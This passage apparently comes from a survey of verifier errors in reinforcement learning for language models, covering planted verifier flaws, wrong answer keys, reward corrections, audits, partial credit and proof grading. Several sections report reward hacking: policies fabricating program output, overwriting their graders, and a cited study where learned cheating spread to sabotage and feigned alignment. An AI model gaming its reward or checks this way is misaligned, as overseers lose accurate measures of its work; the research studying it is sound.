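In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors using sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answers are known, they could start with a perfect verifier, introduce one kind of error and still measure the policy's true accuracy. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an Olmo model with 7 billion for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem. They distinguish four outcomes: *ideal* training, in which the verifier makes almost no errors; *delay*, in which accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level; *plateau*, in which accuracy stops improving too early;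 and *collapse*, in which accuracy eventually falls.

| Planted error | Qwen's accuracy | Olmo's accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
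| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Olmo reached 80.0% but was still 13.5 points short when training ended, so "delay" understates the harm. But systematic false positives were clearly worse than even a 50% rate of random false positives.

The two keywords led to different results because the policies built different kinds of responses around them. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then mostly calculated correctly. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. Before this training, the Qwen model solved 86.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Afterward, it solved 90.0% with "Certainly" and 4.0% with "python".

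Accepting near misses stopped training in another way. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to get close to the right one. Rewards within nearly every group were then equal, so the advantages were zero. Egashira and colleagues also tried halving the accepted range by allowing errors only above, or only below, the right answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the results worse. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy towards systematic over- or underestimates.

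False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both could then earn rewards for correct answers, and accuracy rose after a delay. False negatives can still cause a plateau if the policy can't avoid them, as when a verifier rejects all answers in some subject.

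### Why the initial error rate predicts little

By the measure *J*, the verifier that rejected English looked almost useless at the start, yet the policy learned. A verifier with a rare trigger for false positives can look nearly perfect and still ruin the policy. Egashira and colleagues identify two properties of a trigger that matter more: how often the policy produces it before training, and its *conditional advantage*. The latter is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier:

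$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

where *n* responses contain the trigger and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are their true advantages. *C* is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than average.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are correct. The standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct response has a true advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. Two different words each appear in 100 responses, and a faulty verifier accepts everything that contains its trigger word:

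| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses among the 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Conditional advantage | −0.375 | +0.5 |
| Initial false positive rate | 95/800 = 11.9% | 60/800 = 7.5% |
| Initial *J* | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Reward with the trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward without it | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Both verifiers have a high *J* and strongly reward the trigger. If the policy came to use its trigger every time and otherwise stayed the same, accuracy would collapse from 20% to 5% with trigger A and rise to a plateau of 40% with trigger B. Every response would then pass, so the reward would no longer push accuracy up or down.

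The trigger's initial frequency affects whether the policy takes it up at all. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, including these:

| Phrase that triggers acceptance | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
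| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the policy repeatedly restated its instructions. With four responses per problem, "reason step by" would initially appear in about 42% of groups and "let me verify" in about 22%. The rarer phrase has fewer chances to be rewarded before the policy learns to solve the problems honestly, and once most honest responses pass, using the phrase adds little reward. The rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread anyway, because they appeared alongside correct answers.

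The trigger's reliability matters for a similar reason. When "python" worked only 50% of the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier, because a policy that solves more than half of the problems without the trigger gets more reward than one that writes made-up programs. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100.

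The same verifier flaw can also affect models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the two base models had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had only caused a plateau in the base models, made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested. Egashira and colleagues think this happened because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not train it to improve.

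These experiments used simple arithmetic and deliberately planted errors, but similar failures occur with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that accepted empty openings such as "Thought Process:", after which 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of that phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In the experiment by Helff and colleagues, training against the logic checker that rewarded lists of train names led to a plateau.

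Plesner and colleagues also replaced their test suite with model judges that had to predict whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, so a low false negative rate wasn't enough to prevent the decline. They did only one training run per judge.

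### Good enough or destructive?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues. It responds to reports that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from correct ones. An earlier dataset used a Qwen model's supposedly wrong answers as keys, but some of them were correct. Zhu and Kang removed those and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys.

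The model trained on wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on a sample of MATH problems than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Models trained with fewer wrong keys lost less. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all were.

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the disagreement by pointing out that the two papers study different errors. Plesner and colleagues draw new random errors every time a problem comes up, so the mistakes tend to cancel, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also answers that the model already tended to give. During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones, because repeating its old mistakes was easier than finding correct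 solutions.

Calculating *J* separately for each problem can help explain the difference. Suppose the answer key for one problem is wrong, and the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the key's answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. The verifier rejects every correct response and accepts half of the wrong ones, so *J* for this problem is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training makes the policy worse at it. If 10% of problems are like this and the rest have perfect keys, the verifier accepts an average of 5% of wrong responses and rejects an average of 10% of correct ones. The overall *J* is then 0.85, even though the policy is learning the wrong answer to a tenth of the problems.

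By contrast, Zhang places the original MBPP tests well inside the region where *J* is positive, which fits the finding that training did not amplify wrong programs.

Naturally occurring errors in answer keys can also do serious damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters. They graded the models on a corrected test set, so errors in the test don't explain the gap.

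Some results don't fully fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so conclusions about tolerance of wrong rewards may apply more to Qwen than to language models in general.

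### Cheating that comes from elsewhere or spreads

A policy can also learn to exploit a verifier's errors from the examples it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues with a test bed called Countdown-Code, in which the policy can overwrite the program that grades it. Six models first imitated example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

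Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance plateaued. These numbers are too small to show that the imitation examples made cheating more common, but cheating had worse consequences with the imitation stage. The examples are easy to fix, since removing those that earned their reward without solving the task removed the cheating that models had learned by imitation.

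In another experiment in the survey, policies that could overwrite their evaluator tried to cheat early on and failed, went back to attempting the problems honestly, and later succeeded in cheating. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the programming problems.

More worryingly, learning to cheat may change a model's behavior on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-like prompts restored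 good behavior in chats, but the misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the misbehavior came partly from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

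### Correcting the reward

If a verifier's error rates are known, its rewards can be adjusted so that they are right on average. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by *J* does this:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

where *r̃* is the verifier's reward. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted response gets 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A correct response then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

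Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a "backward" correction with this property. GRPO would cancel it, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant shift or scaling. Gupta and Joshi note that developers therefore have to apply such corrections after the normalisation. Even then, dividing by *J* amounts to a higher learning rate if the error rates are the same for every problem. The division also magnifies the noise, tenfold when *J* is 0.1.

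As an alternative, Cai and colleagues propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model judge. When the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the trained policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

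These methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rate for training data in which half of the answer keys were wrong, and it still didn't help consistently. An average error rate doesn't identify the problems on which the reward favors incorrect answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against errors that the policy can exploit.

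For exploitable errors, developers can try to repair the verifier instead. In one experiment from the survey, researchers searched for short outputs that fooled a model judge and trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But a new search found other outputs that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

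### What training data cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, determine from training records whether a policy is exploiting the verifier, however complete those records are.

A model might be trained to replace a series of digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checks only the last two digits. If the designer cares only about those two digits, every accepted answer is correct, but if all the digits matter, some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same kinds of responses. Any test for verifier errors that uses only the training records will therefore flag both cases equally often.

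The same argument shows that no method using only the records is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. An error in one case may be a correct answer in another, and the records don't show which case applies. A reader who knows the rules could spot a wrong digit at once, but that knowledge did not come from the verifier.

Moya and colleagues also derive the conditions under which accepted errors spread. The larger their share of accepted answers, the more of the reward they receive. Training can also favor them indirectly, if the changes that make correct answers more likely increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. In a simulation, when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout training. When they made up 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The verifier's reward rose in all three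 cases.

An *audit* uses a person or a more reliable method to check whether a response accepted by the verifier is correct. Moya and colleagues use audit results to find the policy change that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect how fast total acceptance grows. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so if errors fall while total acceptance grows as before, correct responses must increase.

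They tested this on the digit task with a language model of half a billion parameters. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check. The table shows results on test prompts:

| Training | Correct answers |
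|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

GRPO alone reached 99.4% acceptance, so the failure didn't show in its reward. However, the task was designed to make cheating easy, and the audits were always correct. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses could also require hundreds of thousands of audits in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million responses.

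Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier for one step in ten, learning was mostly delayed rather than stalled at a plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases, the policy continued to use the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

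Detecting a problem takes far fewer audits than correcting one. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong response. A single sample at the start of training is not enough, because in the arithmetic experiments the rate at which the verifier accepted wrong answers rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a more reliable measure of correctness alongside the reward.

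## How should partly correct work be rewarded?

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a proof that misses one case out of ten earns the same as an empty page. The loss is greatest on hard problems, where every response in a group may fail and the policy then learns nothing from the attempts, however much they differed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition programming with an all-or-nothing reward, and typically 60% to 70% of groups gave no signal. (That share includes groups in which every response passed.)

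Partial credit gives more groups a signal, but each way of awarding it has its own loophole:

| Reward | What it measures | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | How many of the prepared inputs the program handles | Printing the most common output, or handling only easy inputs |
| Points per sub-answer | How many of the requested answers match the key | Listing many candidates, or skipping the hard parts |
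| Credit for near misses | How far the number is from the reference answer | Estimating instead of calculating |
| Marks out of seven for a proof | How much of the argument a grader thinks is there | Imitating the outline of a correct proof |

Designers can close some of these loopholes with a better formula. If each correct root of the cubic with roots 7, −1 and −2 earns a third of a point, a response that lists every whole number from −10 to 10 gets full marks. A better formula divides the number of correct roots by the number of distinct values that appear in the response or the key. The long list then earns 3/21, while an answer of 7 and −1 earns 2/3.

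Near misses are harder to reward fairly, because a number's distance from the answer may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. If the answer is 63, a guess of 60 is off by 5%, while a response that adds correctly but swaps the digits and writes 36 is off by 43%. A reward that rises as the number gets closer would keep rewarding improvement, unlike the planted error that accepted everything within 10%, but it would still score the guess higher than the correct addition.

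### The program that always prints "no"

Suppose the reward for a programming task is the fraction of tests passed, and six of the ten tests expect the output "no". A program that always prints "no" earns 0.6, while a program with the right method and a small bug might fail half of the tests and earn only 0.5.

Now put the "no" program in a group with three programs that fail every test. The rewards are (0.6, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.26, so GRPO's advantages are

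$$\frac{0.6-0.15}{0.26}\approx +1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.15}{0.26}\approx -0.58$$

If advantages are computed by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, the rewards (0.6, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both give +1.73 for the first solution and −0.58 for each of the others. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. The rewards (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same advantages too. With ten tests per problem, a solution that passes one more test than the others gets the same advantage as a complete solution in a group where the others pass none.

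Some designers cap partial credit. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), a program that passes every test earns 1, and one that passes only some earns 0.6 times the fraction passed. The "no" program would then earn 0.36. The table shows what this does to its advantage:

| Rewards in the group | Complete solution | Always "no" | Fails every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction: 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
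| Capped: 0.36, 0, 0, 0 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Fraction: 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |
| Capped: 1, 0.36, 0, 0 | +1.62 | +0.05 | −0.83 |
| All or nothing: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The cap almost removes the push towards the "no" program when the group contains a complete solution. It has no effect in groups without a complete solution, which are the groups partial credit was supposed to help.

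Leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the differences in size. The "no" program would get +0.45 in the first group, compared with +0.75 for a complete solution, and a one-test lead would get only +0.075. Wang and colleagues' method omits the division, and their model solved 40.44% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 38.05% with the division restored.

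### All the tests or a fraction of them?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards directly. They trained three models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, sampling 16 programs for each problem. One comparison used RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The scores are averages over two test sets with 403 problems in total:

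| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, fraction | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Fractional rewards were never clearly better, and they led to a slightly lower pass@16 in all four comparisons, by seven to nine problems each time. They sped up early learning with GRPO, but less so with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division amplifies partial successes while complete ones are scarce.

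Mistral found something similar with a 24-billion-parameter model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that with a fractional reward, Mistral discarded only a third as much data, but after 250 steps the model scored 2% lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

To find out why the extra signal helps so little, Li and colleagues looked at 392 tasks for which none of the 16 programs passed every test. When they updated the model once on each group of programs, the probability of a known correct program barely rose. The same kind of update clearly raised it when they added a correct program to the group.

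The wrong programs pushed the model's training in different directions. A language model sorted them into those that needed only a small repair and those with a fundamentally wrong approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of these (36.5%) the highest-scoring program had the wrong approach. One task was to find, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. The huge products made it too slow for the largest inputs, but it passed 84% of the tests and outscored a program that was closer to a full solution.

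The fraction of tests passed carries some information, since the repairable program scored at least as high in the other 202 tasks. But it is misleading often enough that much of the extra signal is lost.

### Making each test count for the right amount

Part of the problem is that test suites contain many easy tests and few hard ones, so progress on a hard test hardly changes the score. In 53% of the problems Wang and colleagues used, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one before training.

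Test suites in software projects are even more lopsided, because most of the tests check that existing features still work. An agent can pass these tests by changing nothing. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 30-billion-parameter agent for the fraction of tests passed, and its performance collapsed early in training. Among patches that changed the pass rate, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages.

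Their alternative groups tests that gave the same results on every patch and counts each group once. A group's weight is proportional to the share of distinct patch behaviors that fail it. Suppose 95 tests pass already and 5 new ones should pass after the fix, and the agent submits these three patches:

| Patch | Fraction of tests passed | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.95 | 0.2 |
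| Passes 3 new tests but breaks 4 old ones | 0.94 | 0.2 |
| Passes 3 new tests and breaks nothing | 0.98 | 0.4 |

The 91 old tests that every patch passes get no weight. The 4 broken tests form one group and the 3 solved tests another. One patch in three fails each group, so each group gets a weight of 0.2. The 2 tests that no patch passes get the remaining 0.6. With these weights, doing nothing no longer beats an attempt that makes some progress.

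With this method, the agent solved 38.30% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, compared with 34.63% for an all-or-nothing reward. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, it solved 20.16% instead of 16.54%. The full method also scores the code partway through each attempt, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Reweighting alone produced most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro. All the runs used the same training seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The method also improved a second model, with or without division by the standard deviation.

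Wang and colleagues give less weight to easy tests and to tests that are similar in difficulty to many others, and they add a separate reward for passing the whole suite. With this method, the model solved 40.44% of Codeforces problems when allowed up to four attempts at each, compared with 31.61% with the standard all-or-nothing reward and 29.41% when the reward was simply the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit explains only part of the gain, because the method still reached 34.68% without it. With a single attempt per problem, the average gain across six benchmarks was only 1.26 points.

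### Marks out of seven

A written proof has no tests to count, so olympiad graders follow a *marking scheme*, which divides seven points among the steps of a known solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) studied how well language models reproduce such marks. Human experts graded 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems. When more than one expert graded a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

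The best automatic grader took the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3, which saw a reference solution and the marking scheme. Its marks were within one point of the experts' for 77.7% of proofs, with an average error of 0.93 points. When o3 marked each proof only once, without the reference or the scheme, its marks were off by 1.68 points on average and were especially inflated for bad proofs.

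Ma and colleagues also used graders to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points with the seven-point grader and 2.48 with one that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect". Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. This is good evidence that part marks carry useful information, but training is a harder test of a grader than choosing among finished proofs, because the policy can learn what the grader overlooks.

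Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found less reassuring results. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most and is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance agreement. Two experts reached 0.76. With standard prompting, every model scored below 0.70 even when given the marking scheme and a reference solution, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

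A common mistake was to add up points for later steps that an early error had made worthless. One of Ma and colleagues' marking schemes shows how this happens. The problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the points are:

1. One point for reducing the problem to a simpler case.
2. Two points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position.
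3. Two points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. Two points for proving that no such polynomial can have only distinct real roots.

If step 2 is wrong, step 3 should earn no points because it depends on step 2, but step 4 is a separate fact and should still earn its points. The proof should get 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. A grader that scores each line separately may give 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5.

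Ospanov and colleagues describe a solution that defined its central graph incorrectly. Experts gave it 0, while GPT-5 mini gave it an average of 0.75 without the marking scheme and 5.62 with it. The model gave no points for defining the graph but gave partial credit for applying a theorem to that same graph. Ospanov and colleagues explain that the scheme replaces one judgment of the whole proof with several separate ones, and a flawed proof can match each line of the scheme by using the expected terms.

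They describe this as a weakness of smaller models and report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do carry the error forward. But size isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro's most common mark for a solution to the same problem was 6 points, when the solution deserved 0. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts didn't help, since the attempts usually agreed. Having the model defend every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences worked better, cutting Gemini's average overmarking from 1.38 points to 0.34.

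The two studies differ mainly in the proofs they used. The same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had an agreement of 0.80 on Ma and colleagues' proofs but only 0.36 on those with planted errors. The planted errors are hard to notice because the rest of the text follows the reference solution. Proofs with planted errors are also a better guide to the risk in training, because rewarding a policy for following the expected outline encourages it to write proofs like these.

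### When partial credit helps, and what to try instead

Partial credit is most useful when complete successes are too rare to learn from and a higher score usually means that a response is closer to complete success. In that case, partial credit may be needed only at the start of training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this approach for programming problems that a model had never solved. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave the model some nonzero rewards, but it still passed every test less than 1% of the time, and progress soon levelled off. After training switched to an all-or-nothing reward, the model suddenly found the key strategy.

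Li and colleagues tried the same switch after 256 of their 768 steps, and the model ended at 40.6%, the same score as the all-or-nothing run. Their model had less need of a warm-up because, with either reward, it could solve about 77% of its training problems at least once.

A developer can also keep the all-or-nothing reward and make the problems easier. If the chance of passing rises from 5% to 30%, the share of eight-response groups with at least one pass rises from 34% to 94%. *What Broke & Why* recommends an easier task, a curriculum that gradually becomes harder, and a check before training that groups contain both passes and failures. The REASONING GYM experiment with longer and longer words used such a curriculum.

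*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a way to adjust the difficulty of a single problem by starting new attempts partway through earlier ones. Starting from a promising point makes a hard problem easier. The aim is a pass rate of about 50%, because a group of eight attempts with four passes gives 16 pass-fail pairs, while one with a single pass gives only 7. The method discards groups with no passes, so it can't help with a problem that the policy never solves.

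In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested reinforcement learning on a task that a 1.5-billion-parameter model always failed. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. Two methods that reward single steps also failed, because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Using estimates from a stronger model produced nonzero rewards for about half of the steps, but the smaller model still didn't learn the task.

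Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm or the reward. Not all easier graphs worked, however. When the added graphs had two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly instead of backtracking. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

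## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. Any answer checker will accept this because the answer is right, but the method is wrong. Including 16/64, there are 360 fractions below 1 made of two-digit numbers without zeros in which the numerator's last digit is the same as the denominator's first. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A policy rewarded for cancelling digits in one of these four would be learning a method that fails on the other 356.

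To find out how often this happens, someone has to read the reasoning behind right answers. If a model answers a share *A* of problems correctly, and a share *V* both correctly and with sound reasoning, the flawed share of its right answers is

$$F = \frac{A - V}{A}$$

For a model with *A* = 80% and *V* = 60%, *F* is 25%, although *A* and *V* differ by 20 percentage points. Some studies report *F*, and others report the difference in points. A proof contest score measures neither, because a model can also score low by failing to find an answer.

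### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the final answer alone. Four annotators then studied its right answers to competition problems and sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0 | 34 |
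| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Checking that *n*² + *n* is even for 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every *n* | 21 |
| Unexplained jump ("miracle step") | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

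These counts don't show what share of responses are flawed, because they leave out the responses without flaws. They also count minor and serious faults together. One extra line would fix the division by *x*, whereas a response with an unexplained jump is missing the argument itself.

One response can contain several flaws. A problem in the sample asks for all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation, and the answer is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1. After two wrong guesses, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it and tested it only for *n* = 1. While trying to show that no other pair works, it calculated *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n*. This error seemed to prove that its own answer fails, but it still declared that answer the only solution.

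### Right answers without any reasoning

A model's likely guesses can include the right answer before it writes any reasoning. Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. Chance can't explain this, because answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

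For problems with unexplained jumps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. If the comparison rests on the 21 jumps in the table, the difference is about four problems. The model may also have narrowed down the answer without having seen the problem before. For a problem whose answer is 809, its candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which doesn't look like a clear memory of the answer.

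### Why a selected set cannot give a general rate

To see whether stronger models have the same weakness, Mang and colleagues put together 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then counted flawed solutions among the right answers of four leading models of 2025:

| Model | Right answers | With flawed reasoning | Flawed share |
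|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

So the flaws aren't limited to small models. But bad reasoning is known to reach the right answer on these problems, so the rates are weak evidence about other problems. Suppose the 32 problems came from a set of 500, and a model solved all 500, with flawed reasoning on 30% of the selected problems and 2% of the rest. Its overall flawed share would be (0.30 × 32 + 0.02 × 468)/500, or about 4%.

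### Rewarding the argument

Mang and colleagues also retrained the small model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each problem that targeted the six kinds of flaw. For example, a criterion might require the solution to check the conditions under which a step is allowed. A second small model, trained to imitate Gemini's grading, scored each response against these criteria from 0 to 10. This score replaced the reward for the final answer.

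Unexplained jumps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Ignored preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unproved assumptions fell from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

The flaw counts from before and after retraining call for caution because Gemini made them and also supplied the criteria and marks used to train the policy. In a comparison with human labels, Gemini was fairly accurate (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90) and didn't favor the retrained model. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria and how much from having a strong model as the teacher.

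### How the judging changes the result

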